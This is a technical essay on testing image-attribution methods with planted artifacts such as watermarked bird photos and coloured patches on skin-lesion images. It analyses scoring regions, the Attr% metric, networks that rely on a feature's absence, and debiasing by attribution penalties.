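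At r = 1 every label stays as it was, so p* is 100% and no accuracy can exceed it. A network that classifies every image correctly may be using the watermark, the bird or both, as in the experiment with birds on sky and dogs on bamboo. *AttributionLab* gives a very small example, with a training set of one image per class. Each image contains one object in the centre and another near the edge. The trained network classified both images correctly, and it still did so when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it classified one of the two correctly, which is chance. The paper concludes that the network ignored the central objects, although they predict the label perfectly. Two test images are little evidence about how often this happens.

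### A bare edge as evidence

Zhou and colleagues explain the need for a joint region with the example of watermarks on two edges. Positive images have a watermark at the top, and negative images have one at the bottom. Several rules classify all of them correctly:

| Rule | Where the evidence is | Answer if neither edge has a watermark | Answer if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" if the top has a watermark, otherwise "negative" | Top | Negative | Positive |
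| "Negative" if the bottom has a watermark, otherwise "positive" | Bottom | Positive | Negative |
| "Positive" if the top has one and the bottom does not, otherwise "negative" | Both edges | Negative | Negative |

The rules disagree only about images that are not in the dataset, so test accuracy cannot distinguish them. An experimenter could test the network on photographs with no watermark or with two, but its behavior on these unfamiliar images may not show which rule it uses on familiar ones.

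Suppose the network follows the rule that uses only the top of the image. It classifies an image as negative because the top has no watermark, and the watermark at the bottom does not affect the decision. A correct map of this decision highlights the top edge, which shows only sky or leaves.

The usual score for such a map is the attribution share, which Zhou and colleagues write as Attr%. For a region F in an image with D pixels, where sᵢ is the attribution score of pixel i, it is

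Attr%(F) = (sum of |sᵢ| over the pixels in F) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all D pixels)

Suppose a map of a negative image, whose watermark is on the bottom edge, puts 0.6 of its attribution on the top edge, 0.1 on the bottom edge and 0.3 elsewhere. The map scores 0.1 on the region of the image's own watermark and 0.7 on the joint region. If each edge strip covers a tenth of the image, a map of random noise would average 0.1 on the bottom strip and 0.2 on the joint region. The narrower mask therefore makes the map look no better than noise, even though most of its attribution is in the region the model can be using.

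If only one class has a watermark, the narrower mask fails on negative images. They receive the blank manipulation, whose effective region is empty, so every map scores zero, even a perfect one. The joint region is the watermark's rectangle for both classes. At r = 0.5 and 95% accuracy, the network must classify at least 90% of the photographs as negative without the watermark and positive with it. When those photographs have no watermark, the network classifies them as negative because it is missing.

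People also base decisions on what is absent. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a doctor who pays attention to the symptoms a patient does not have, and a network that distinguishes Irish setters from Sussex spaniels partly by the absence of a spaniel's features. The paper uses the term "encoded absence" for cases where adding a concept to the input lowers a neuron's activation. A network can encode an absence with ordinary parts: a unit that responds to the concept, a negative weight from that unit to the neuron, and another source of activation that keeps the neuron active when the concept is missing.

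### How a method can credit something that isn't there

Attribution methods differ in whether they give absence any credit. Let t be 1 if the top has a watermark and 0 if it does not, and let the network's score for "negative" be 1 − t. On a negative image, t is 0 and the score is 1. The gradient with respect to t is −1, so a gradient map highlights the top. Integrated Gradients gives the top no credit if the baseline also has no watermark, because the image and the baseline then do not differ there. With SHAP, if half of the comparison images have a watermark at the top, the average score is 0.5, so learning that t is 0 raises it by 0.5, and the top gets that amount. (Real methods score pixels rather than a single variable t, so their maps are messier than this.)

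An attribution map can mark the absence of a feature only if that feature has a definite place in the image. The watermark has a fixed rectangle, so the pixels there can receive attribution even when the watermark is missing, but a missing spaniel's snout has no particular place in a picture of a setter. Inserted words present the same problem. In a text experiment in *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models*, Zhou (2023) added words to the inputs of one class only and left the other class out of the scoring, on the grounds that feature attribution cannot explain a prediction by the absence of a feature. This is reasonable when there is nothing to highlight, but the scores then apply to only half of the network's decisions.

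### The same union from the data side

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, also take a union, although they start from a data-based ground truth. Each of their images is 64 by 64 pixels and shows a shape made of four square blocks on a background. One class has a T near the top left, and the other has an L near the bottom right. They count a pixel as important if it is statistically associated with the label. The pixels under the T count as important for both classes, because they are brighter when the T is present. They call the absence of one shape "just as informative" as the presence of the other. Each shape covers 256 pixels before smoothing, about 6% of the image, so the union covers about 12.5%. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, and *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) use the same rule for shapes in fixed positions.

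Zhou and colleagues' region includes everything a network could be using to exceed p*. In these simple designs, it is the same as the set of pixels whose values carry information about the label. That statistical definition describes only the data, so the accuracy check is needed to show that a particular network uses the region.

### A boundary, not a map

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a ground truth as a list of numbers, one for the true contribution of each feature. The joint effective region shows only the largest area that the planted information can occupy, and the network may use just a small part of it. The network might recognise the watermark by the letter M and ignore the digits, or rely on one corner of a blurred border, in which case a correct map would leave most of the region dark.

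*AttributionLab* cites the work of Zhou and colleagues as a design that cannot guarantee which features a network learns. It gives the example of a network that recognises squares, which might use the whole square, its sides or just its corners. This objection is right about features inside the region, but the reassigned labels still settle whether the network uses the watermark or the bird.

A fair score should therefore not require a map to fill the region. The attribution share does not, because it is the same whether the attribution inside the region is spread out or falls on a few pixels. Clark and colleagues use essentially the same ratio for this reason, and say that a model using only a subset of the important pixels "must be considered equally correct".

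But some bad maps also score well. With watermarks on both edges, a method that ignored the network and highlighted any visible lettering would get a perfect score on every image, even if the network never used the bottom edge. Watermarking only one class exposes this method, because the negative images have no lettering to highlight. This simpler design is therefore a stricter test of whether a method can show the absence of a watermark.

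### When the artifact can appear anywhere

The joint region grows with the number of places where the artifact might be. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) describes three datasets with planted squares and original labels. In pictures of foxes and cats, the square is in the top left corner for foxes and the top right for cats, so the joint region is two small corners. In pictures of triangles, the square is at a random height in the leftmost column for one class and the rightmost column for the other, so the joint region is two columns. In bird photographs, a red or green square can be almost anywhere, so the joint region is nearly the whole image.

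When the union is the whole image, every map has an attribution share of 1, so the test can't distinguish between maps. Even a moderately large region makes the score harder to interpret. If the watermark's rectangle covers 40% of the image, a random map averages 0.4, so a score of 0.5 is much closer to chance than it would be for a rectangle that covers 5%.

Benchmarks whose shapes vary in position usually mark only the shape present in each image. Clark and colleagues do this in a version of their task where the T and the L can appear in any position and in four orientations. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) does the same with circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. It uses the same distribution of backgrounds for all six classes, so the background alone cannot predict the class. This serves the same purpose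 as label reassignment, but for images composed from scratch.

The smaller masks bring back the problem of absence. A network could detect only T's and output "L" whenever it finds none. Its evidence for "L" would then be the absence of a T from the entire image. A correct map might therefore spread over the whole image, and scoring it against the mask around the L would count that as an error. It is hard to say how often trained networks do this. With two shapes, the default class could be half of the dataset, but with six, a network could treat at most one class as the default, so this objection probably doesn't apply to most of the masks. Zhou and colleagues restrict the artifact to a rectangle, which lets it move without making the region useless.

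### What may still matter outside the region

Zhou and colleagues write that features outside the joint region "absolutely cannot contribute to the high performance". This claim is stronger than the accuracy argument supports. The argument shows that the network uses something inside the region, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses something outside it.

If r is above 0.5, the bird still partly predicts the new label, and a network may combine it with the watermark. At r = 0.5, the bird and its surroundings carry no information about the label by themselves, but they can still help a network read the watermark, for instance by showing the picture's overall brightness.

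Features outside the region can also change a network's score without changing its decisions. Let w be 1 if there is a watermark and b be 1 if the sky is blue, and suppose a network computes 10w + 4b and answers "positive" when the total is above 7. It gets every image right, because the watermark always decides the answer. But when both features are present, the sky supplies 4 of the 14 points. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, starting from a baseline with neither feature, would correctly give the watermark an attribution share of only 0.71.

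Training should shrink the weight on the sky, since the sky only makes the scores less reliable, and Zhou and colleagues expect uninformative features to lose influence as performance improves. They also argue that a network with over 95% accuracy gets that accuracy from the planted artifact, so the share should be close to 1. That is reasonable for a well-trained network at r = 0.5, and a share near zero would be strong evidence against a method. A share of 0.7 or 0.8 is harder to judge, because accuracy limits how often the sky can change the answer but not how much it can change the score.

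## Watermarked birds: how five methods scored

Zhou and colleagues altered bird photographs to simulate a familiar problem in which a network does surprisingly well on a hard task, and its developers learn only later that it relied on an artifact of how they collected the images. They wanted to know whether attribution maps would have revealed the artifact. They presented an early version of the work at a workshop in 2021 and the full paper at the AAAI conference in 2022, so the networks and methods date from that time.

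Every network was a ResNet-34 trained from random weights. Only images with the positive label had an artifact, which was one of the five types described earlier. Scoring used the joint effective region.

The methods were the gradient map, SmoothGrad with 50 noisy copies of each image, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Exact SHAP values take far too much computation for an image, so Zhou and colleagues used an approximation, GradientSHAP, which resembles Integrated Gradients with many baselines:

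scoreᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

The average runs over random values of α between 0 and 1 and over a set of background images x′. This set was the whole test set, and about half of its images contain the artifact when r = 0.5.

### SHAP's 69%

The score is the attribution share, Attr%, which is the fraction of total absolute attribution that falls inside a region. If a random map gives every pixel the same expected absolute score, its share is about |F|/D, where |F| is the number of pixels in the region and D is the number in the image. For a region covering 40% of the image, that is about 0.40.

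In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species with a random type of artifact and with labels reassigned at r = 0.5. They scored the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% test accuracy. Only the artifact predicts the label in this setting, so they expected a share close to 1 regardless of the region's size.

No method consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image on average. Zhou and colleagues do not correct this figure for chance. Rescaling it so that a random map scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1 gives

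(0.69 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.48

SHAP was therefore about halfway between a random map and a perfect one. The 0.48 is approximate because both percentages are averages over networks whose regions differed in size. The scores also depended heavily on the type of artifact. This is a serious problem because a developer looking for an unknown artifact can't choose the method that suits it.

Some of the shortfall may not come from errors in the methods. As the blue-sky example showed, a correct map can assign some attribution to pixels outside the region. Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse. ResNet-34's last layer divides a 224-by-224 image into a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, and some attribution will spill over the edge of a narrow stripe even if the map highlights the right place. Neither effect explains a share close to chance.

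### Does the share grow as the network learns?

The second experiment followed the same kind of networks during training. At r = 0.5, by the argument in the previous section, a network with expected accuracy p must base its decision on the region for at least a fraction 2p − 1 of the photographs. That minimum is 20% at 60% accuracy, 50% at 75% and 90% at 95%, so the attribution share should rise with accuracy.

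SHAP's share did so most consistently on watermarks. For the other methods and artifacts, the trend was slight or noisy. Zhou and colleagues wrote more bluntly on their conference poster that the computed importance "hardly track[s] test performance".

A flat line can be correct, however. A network at 60% accuracy may already rely mainly on the watermark but use it poorly, in which case a correct map would give the watermark a high share from the start. A share that starts low and stays low while accuracy climbs to 95% counts against the method.

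A later experiment found a similar mismatch with a different method. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and varied the proportion of training images with a watermark. It ranked the watermark's attribution against that of other parts of the image, with 1 as the highest rank. Once the proportion passed 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the change in accuracy caused by the watermark grew from 3.6% to 50%. At that point, the network relied only on the watermark, answering "zebra" whenever it was present and "horse" whenever it was absent.

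A rank of 2.3 leaves little room for improvement, so this is weaker evidence of a fault than it first appears. The map also had the advantage of ranking the watermark highly before the network depended on it heavily. But a developer could not have used the rank to tell whether the network had picked up a minor shortcut or had learned nothing about zebras.

### Fainter artifacts

In the third experiment, Zhou and colleagues varied how visible the artifact was and kept its region fixed. They trained 20 networks for each artifact, in groups of five that differed only in visibility. The watermark's font size, for instance, ranged from 7 to 15 pixels.

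If the network uses the artifact, the map should not depend on how visible the artifact is to a person. But Zhou and colleagues foresaw that some methods might suit faint artifacts better than others. A faint artifact may require the network to respond more steeply to small changes, which would help a gradient map, but LIME's patches may not separate it from its surroundings.

SHAP's share on watermarks increased with font size, so it found large watermarks more easily than small ones. This is a drawback because a person looking through the photographs would probably notice a large watermark without any attribution map. The other combinations of method and artifact showed no consistent trend. Ideally their shares would have been near 1 however visible the artifact was, but they were lower, so the methods missed faint artifacts and often missed conspicuous ones too.

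### When the bird also predicts the label

In the first three experiments, the bird was useless for predicting the label. The fourth experiment raised r from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, which made the bird more useful. Zhou and colleagues trained 120 networks, half on pairs of similar species and half on pairs that are easy to tell apart, and all exceeded 95% accuracy.

For r above 0.5, the accuracy argument no longer implies a share near 1, so they needed another standard. They took the Shapley value and used it to divide the network's accuracy between two "players", the manipulated features M inside the region and the original features O outside it. Let a(·) be the network's accuracy when only the listed features are available. With two players there are two orders of revealing them, and M's value is the average of what it adds in each:

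v(M) = ½ [a(M) − a(nothing) + a(M and O) − a(O)]

v(O) = ½ [a(O) − a(nothing) + a(M and O) − a(M)]

With no information, accuracy is 0.5. With both sets of features, it is the network's normal accuracy p. The artifact alone determines the label, so they also set a(M) = p. The original features cannot give an accuracy above r, so a(O) ≤ r. Substituting these values gives

v(M) = ½ [2p − 0.5 − a(O)] and v(O) = ½ [a(O) − 0.5]

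The two add up to ½(2p − 1). Dividing v(M) by this sum turns it into a share, and replacing a(O) with its maximum, r, gives the lower bound:

share of M ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a perfect network with r = 0.8, the bound is (2 − 0.8 − 0.5) / (2 − 1) = 0.7, so the region should receive at least 70% of the attribution. The bound is 1 at r = 0.5 and 0.5 at r = 1.

On watermarks, SHAP's share fell clearly as r rose, as the bound allows. The gradient map also followed the permitted range, but only on watermarked images. Neither pattern appeared for the other artifacts, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Zhou and colleagues found this concerning. They also saw no clear difference between similar and distinct species.

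The standard has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge in an appendix. To find the accuracy from M alone, they compare the network's prediction for one image with the label of another that has the same pixels in M. They do this instead of blacking out the rest of the image because the network has never seen blacked-out images. If the first image has a watermark, so does the second, and both are positive. Losing the rest of the image therefore does not lower accuracy, and a(M) = p. They call this "somewhat counter-intuitive[]" and leave open whether the definition is reasonable.

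The difficulty is clearest at r = 1. Suppose a network identifies every bird correctly and ignores the watermark. All images with a watermark are positive, and the network labels them positive because of the birds, so a(M) is still 1. The formula then gives the watermark half of the credit. A correct map would give the watermark none and so fall outside the permitted range.

This happens because the formula depends only on the network's answers, and all perfect networks give the same answers on this dataset. At r = 0.8, two versions of one photograph have matching labels with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If the pixels outside the region are enough to identify the photograph, a(O) is therefore 0.68 for a perfect network, and the watermark's share is exactly 0.82, whether or not the species look alike. So the formula gives no reason to expect the difference Zhou and colleagues looked for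 between similar and distinct pairs.

The fourth experiment is thus the weakest of the four tests of attribution methods, especially near r = 1, where its results reflect the data more than the network. It is more informative near r = 0.5, where the network must use the artifact to reach high accuracy.

### Why a missing watermark is harder to find

Zhou and colleagues averaged the shares separately for images with and without the artifact. Methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network learns to locate the letters and outputs "negative" by default if it finds none. No particular pixels produce this default output, even though adding letters inside the rectangle would reverse it.

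LIME has difficulty here because greying out patches can remove the letters "IMG" from a photograph but can't add them. If the photograph has a watermark, greying out the patches that contain the letters switches the network's answer from "positive" to "negative", so those patches get large scores. If there is no watermark, the answer stays "negative" whichever patches LIME greys out, and all the scores are close to zero. Attr% then divides one tiny total by another, so the result depends on small fluctuations.

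Similar problems affect the other methods. If a grid in the network's last layer responds to letters, it will be nearly blank when there are no letters, so it will add almost nothing to the Grad-CAM map. The gradient map measures the effect of very small changes, which may be far too small to activate a unit that responds to whole letters. This would explain why, in the fourth experiment, the gradient map followed the expected range only on watermarked images.

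GradientSHAP has a better chance because some of its background images have a watermark, so it can attribute the difference to the rectangle. It would not do this with a plain black background image.

*Feature salience* provides measurements of the gap between presence and absence. Its cat-and-dog networks learned from images in which a watermark at a fixed position was more common on dogs. For each test photograph, the study computed attribution maps with and without the watermark. It divided the average attribution per watermark pixel by the average per pixel over the whole image, so a random map scores 1. As a comparison, it trained other networks on images in which the watermark was equally common on both animals. These are the averages for dog photographs:

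| Method | Watermark goes with dogs: present | Absent | Equally common on both: present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.79 | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.04 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.15 | 1.65 | 1.06 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

Deconvolution is closely related to Guided Backpropagation. The two versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) divide the output score among the units of each earlier layer in turn until they reach the pixels.

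When the watermark was missing, every method gave the area where it would have been little more than the average attribution, although the absence of a watermark with a fixed position is evidence for "cat". GradientSHAP scored 1.79 with the watermark and 1.11 without it. As Attr%, these scores are shares of about 0.22 and 0.13, and chance is 0.12 because the watermark covers 12% of the image. Shares well below 1 are unsurprising, since these networks could also use the animals, but the drop to almost chance is harder to justify. GradientSHAP compared each image with a black one here, which may partly explain the drop.

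The last two columns cast doubt on the successes as well. A watermark that carries no information about the label received almost as much attribution as one that does. An edge-detection filter, which uses no network, scored 1.58 on the same watermarked dogs. *Feature salience* concludes that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous structure in the image. If so, a high share on watermarked birds might partly reflect how bright and sharp the letters are.

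SHAP's result in the second bird experiment partly answers this objection, because its share rose with accuracy even though the letters were as conspicuous at the start of training as at the end. *Feature salience* also reported that GradientSHAP gave watermarked areas less attribution than unmarked ones when bright pixels were stored as low numbers and dark pixels as high ones. This finding also applies less directly to the birds. With a baseline of zero, the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's stored value, so the encoding matters. Zhou and colleagues instead multiplied by the difference from other photographs, and reversing the encoding changes only the sign of that difference.

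The gap also appears outside images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate components. SHAP ranked the affected features above randomly chosen ones 79% of the time when the tester inserted known content, but 52% of the time when the tester removed known content, where guessing gives 50%. The classifier's output moved in the expected direction slightly more often after removals (77%) than after insertions (70%), so a weaker response to removals doesn't explain the difference.

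### What the share leaves out

Attr% uses absolute values, so it ignores the direction of an effect. If a network answers "positive" because of a watermark, a map that marks the watermark as strong evidence against "positive" still gets a perfect score. This may be tolerable for finding artifacts, since the developer would still look in the right place, but it matters more if the developer wants to know how the artifact affects the network's answer.

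The share also treats all attribution outside the region alike. Suppose the region covers 40% of the image and a map has a share of 0.69, SHAP's average. If the other 0.31 is spread evenly over the rest of the image, pixels inside the region are more than three times as bright as those outside, and a developer will probably notice the watermark. If the 0.31 is concentrated on the bird's beak, the beak may be the brightest thing in the map, and the developer may conclude that the network has learned something about terns. A share of 0.40 can come from a map that is uniform and therefore uninformative, or from one with most of its attribution concentrated on the wrong features. SHAP's average does not show which kind of error it made.

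Other scores have different weaknesses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* compares each map with a mask by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. A uniform map scores √0.4, or 0.63, on a mask that covers 40% of the image. A map that evenly highlights a quarter of the mask and nothing else scores only 0.5, although it is correct if the network reads just that part of the watermark. Attr% gives these maps 0.4 and 1, which is the better ranking when the network may use only part of an artifact. Cosine similarity makes more sense for the small geometric shapes in that study, where the mask follows the shape exactly.

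### Newer networks

Later tests cover many more kinds of network, but design changes weaken the comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks. One was convolutional, and seven used some form of transformer, an architecture in which each part of the image can draw on information from other parts. For six of the methods, the study measured the share of attribution inside the outlines of objects in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. This is the same kind of score as Attr%, with a chance level of 0.18.

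No method exceeded 0.60 on any network. Corrected for chance, 0.60 becomes 0.51, close to SHAP's 0.48 on the birds. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because networks trained on ordinary photographs can rely on backgrounds, so a correct map may score well below 1. *DAVE* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for transformers, also measures the share inside boxes around natural objects, so its scores have the same weakness.

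The differences between networks are more informative. Grad-CAM's share was 0.58 on ResNet-50, a larger version of the ResNet-34 used in the bird experiments, but 0.27 on the larger of two EfficientViT networks, which use a form of attention that needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues also ranked the methods by how often the brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the networks' rankings was only 0.35, and GradientSHAP did not come first on any of the eight networks. SHAP's lead on ResNet-34 is therefore a poor guide to which method to use on a modern network.

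The more general finding, that a network can depend on an artifact without the map clearly showing it, has held up better. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) reports that conventional attribution methods failed to expose shortcuts based on small patches. Bacha and George found these shortcuts by tracing a prediction back to regions of particular training images.

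Zhou and colleagues recommend that before developers rely on any attribution method, they train a network that must use a known artifact and check whether the method highlights it. The newer results suggest that this test should use the same architecture as the real network. It should also include a faint artifact and images without the artifact, since a method that finds a large, visible watermark may still fail on both.

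## Skin lesions and coloured patches: models that rely on absence

The watermark on the bird photographs always occupied the same rectangle, so an attribution map could mark where it was missing. Many real artifacts have no fixed position. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive contains skin lesion images that researchers use to train cancer classifiers. Some of the images show an oval coloured patch, used to calibrate colour, next to the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

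A classifier can treat a patch as evidence for "benign", or a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". In the ISIC data, only benign images have patches, so a patch is enough to identify an image as benign. A missing patch is weaker evidence: it multiplies the odds of "benign" by 0.54, because 54% of benign images and all malignant ones lack a patch. If every benign image had a patch, a missing patch would be enough to identify an image as malignant. Hesse and colleagues built this extreme version of the dataset and tried to remove the bias through training.

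### What counts as encoding an absence

Hesse and colleagues define an encoded absence by intervention. Let z be the activation of a neuron, which may be one of the network's outputs, and let x be an input. The neuron encodes the absence of a concept in x if

z(x with the concept) < z(x without the concept)

A concept here is any family of input patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, though concepts that a person can name, such as "dog snouts", are more useful. The definition is causal, so a neuron with low activation on pictures with snouts qualifies only if adding a snout lowers its activation.

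The simplest unit that responds to the absence of a patch combines a negative weight with a constant. It computes z = 1 − p, where p is 1 if an earlier unit detects a patch and 0 if it does not. Without the constant, z would be −1 with a patch and 0 without one, and ReLU, the usual activation function, would set both to 0. Another concept can also provide the positive input in place of the constant. In a standard model of motion detection in fruit flies, a neuron adds rightward motion and subtracts leftward motion, so it responds to rightward motion most strongly when nothing moves left.

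The definition applies to one neuron or one class score, not to the network's decision. Suppose g is 1 if an image contains a green pixel and 0 if it does not, and two classifiers each answer with the higher-scoring class:

| | Score for "green" | Score for "no green" |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | g | 0.5 |
| Classifier B | 0.5 | 1 − g |

In both classifiers, the first score minus the second is g − 0.5, so they always give the same answer. Only classifier B has an output that encodes an absence, and no test of their answers could detect this difference.

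### The green-pixel network

Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network on this task. Its 20,000 training images measure 32 by 32 pixels and are black except for 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue and purple. Half the images also contain one green pixel. The network processes each pixel separately, averages the results over the image, and produces a score for "green" and a score for "no green".

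In the trained network, one internal channel responds to red and blue, and another to green. The "no green" output weights the red-and-blue channel positively and the green channel negatively. Adding a green pixel lowered this output's average score from 0.22 to −0.11, so the output encodes the absence of green. Training did not always converge, and Hesse and colleagues reported the best of five runs, so the experiment shows that a network can learn this solution but not how often it does.

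When the image had a green pixel, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline highlighted it in the map for "green". When the image had none, the map for "no green" highlighted only the red and blue pixels.

The method can only credit the red and blue pixels, because it gives no credit to pixels that match the baseline. The network has no bias terms, so an all-black image scores zero and the attributions of the red and blue pixels must add up to the full 0.22. The map correctly shows that these pixels raise the score. But they are equally common in both classes, and the map does not indicate that green matters.

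*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that with any constant baseline, pixels of the baseline's own colour get no credit, and proposes averaging over baselines drawn from the dataset. GradientSHAP did much the same with the birds. Averaging would help only a little with the green pixel. If a baseline image has its green pixel in the top-left corner, the black pixel in that corner of the input gets credit for not being green. Other baselines have their green pixels elsewhere, so the credit spreads thinly over the image, and a viewer would probably take it for noise.

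Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal, so that the attributions reflect the input and not the baseline. This conflicts with the aim of attributing a prediction to an absent feature, because an input lacks a green pixel only in comparison with images that have one. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no method avoids such choices, and that researchers should report the reference together with the map.

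### Attribution on images of another class

Hesse and colleagues leave the attribution method as it is and change the image. They call this non-target attribution, because it explains the score for one class on an input that belongs to another. To find out what the "no green" score depends on:

1. Take images from the other class, which contain green pixels.
2. Compute the attribution for the "no green" score on these images, keeping the signs.
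3. Look for regions with negative attribution, which are candidates for things that lower the score.

In the green-pixel network, the green pixel now stands out with a strong negative value. In the map for the "green" score on images without green, the red and blue pixels had negative attribution, although they carry no information about the label. The weights show that the network does subtract them, so the map is correct about the model, and evaluating it against a data-based ground truth would wrongly give it a lower score.

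Hesse and colleagues compared this with a counterfactual method, which looks for the smallest region that changes the model's answer when swapped between two images. This method also found the green pixel, but the swap does not show whether the pixel raises one score or lowers the other.

A negative attribution doesn't prove that a network encodes an absence. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, for a broad group of methods, the sign of an attribution does not in general indicate whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. The choice of baseline can cause this mismatch. Suppose that, compared with black, ordinary skin lowers the "malignant" score by 2 and a coloured patch lowers it by 1. The patch gets an attribution of −1, yet pasting it over skin raises the score by 1. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they assume whatever replaces the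 concept has an attribution close to zero, which is not true of the skin in this example.

They therefore checked their maps by inserting the concept. Adding a patch to malignant skin images lowered the average "malignant" score from −0.06 to −0.73, which directly satisfies the definition. The total negative attribution rose from about 927 to 1,469. Almost two thirds of the final amount was present before the patch was added, so a developer who treated every negative region as an encoded absence would get many false positives.

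### Feature visualization by minimization

Non-target attribution requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, because each image needs a map for every class it does not belong to. Hesse and colleagues suggest narrowing the search with feature visualization, which finds inputs that strongly affect a chosen neuron.

Activation maximization finds the input that activates a neuron most. If the neuron encodes the absence of a snout, that input won't show a snout, even though the snout is the concept that matters. Minimization instead finds the input with the lowest activation. It must use the value before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns all negative values into zero and so hides differences between the inputs that suppress the neuron. For large networks, Hesse and colleagues slide a small window over the images in a dataset and keep the eight patches with the lowest activation.

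They tested whether these patches also suppress the neuron inside other pictures. For each channel in the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation:

| Patch inserted | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
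| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches are a control for the effect of pasting any patch. In VGG19, they lowered the activation by 10%, while the least-activating patches lowered it by 68%.

The suppression was statistically significant in all 512 channels of VGG19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that encoded absences are a systematic property of such networks. But the result may be due as much to the definition, which accepts any pattern that lowers a channel's activation. Most channels have some negative weights, so almost any of them can be lowered by some pattern.

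A harder test is whether suppression changes the network's answers. Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel for each correctly classified image and pasted that channel's eight least-activating patches along the image's border. ResNet-50's answer changed for 84% of the images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows another breed of dog also adds evidence for that breed. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the figures were 8.2% and 3.5%. This effect is modest, but the test probably understates it because it used only one channel per image.

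The patches are most interesting where the classes are similar. For example, one channel that supports "Border Collie" had its lowest activations on patches from related breeds such as the Leonberger. Hesse and colleagues hand-picked the three patches shown for each channel from eight candidates, and the full sets are more mixed.

### Penalizing attribution on the patch

*Interpretations are useful* (2019) tried to remove the skin-lesion bias by adding a penalty during training whenever the network places importance on a coloured patch. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) notes that the masks used for this penalty do not fully specify the spurious correlation, because they mark the patch only in images that have one, leaving no patch pixels to penalize in the others.

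Hesse and colleagues measured what slips through this gap. They used 1,168 training images and 524 evaluation images, half benign and half malignant, and added an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and no malignant one. They then fine-tuned a version of ResNet-50 in three ways, with five runs each. Let B be the average absolute attribution for the "benign" score over the patch's pixels, and M the same for the "malignant" score. The training losses were

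- no debiasing: classification loss
- presence debiasing: classification loss + 2λB
- presence and absence debiasing: classification loss + λ(B + M)

The factor of 2 gives both penalties a similar total weight. Only benign training images have patches, so M is always a non-target attribution, computed for "malignant" on a benign image. This table shows the percentage of evaluation images that each network classified correctly, with and without a patch:

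| Training | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 100 | 4 | 99 | 0 |
| Presence debiasing | 96 | 66 | 88 | 17 |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 91 | 74 | 88 | 43 |
| Trained on images without patches | not tested | 84 | 77 | not tested |

Without debiasing, the network classifies images almost entirely by whether they contain a patch. It calls almost all images without patches malignant, so its accuracy on them is 51%. The lesions stayed informative because Hesse and colleagues did not reassign the labels, but adding or removing a patch reverses nearly every answer, which shows that the network relies on the patches.

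Presence debiasing raises accuracy on images without patches to 77%, but the network recognises only 17% of malignant lesions that have a patch next to them. Classifiers A and B show how this can happen. The decision depends on the difference between the two scores, so if the penalty stops the patch from raising the "benign" score, the network can give the same answers if the patch lowers the "malignant" score instead. The maps are consistent with this explanation because they show negative attribution on the patch for the "malignant" score.

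Penalizing both scores prevents this. Accuracy rises 4 points to 81% on images without patches, and 26 points to 43% on malignant images with a patch. The first gain is about the size of the variation between runs, but the second is far larger.

An ordinary attribution map would barely have shown the reliance on absence. On benign images with a patch, the patch's attribution share was 0.40 without debiasing, 0.08 with presence debiasing, and 0.07 with both penalties. The last two shares are almost identical, though one of those networks recognises far more of the patched cancers than the other. The penalty also lowers the quantity that the share measures, so a low share after such training is weak evidence that the patch no longer affects predictions.

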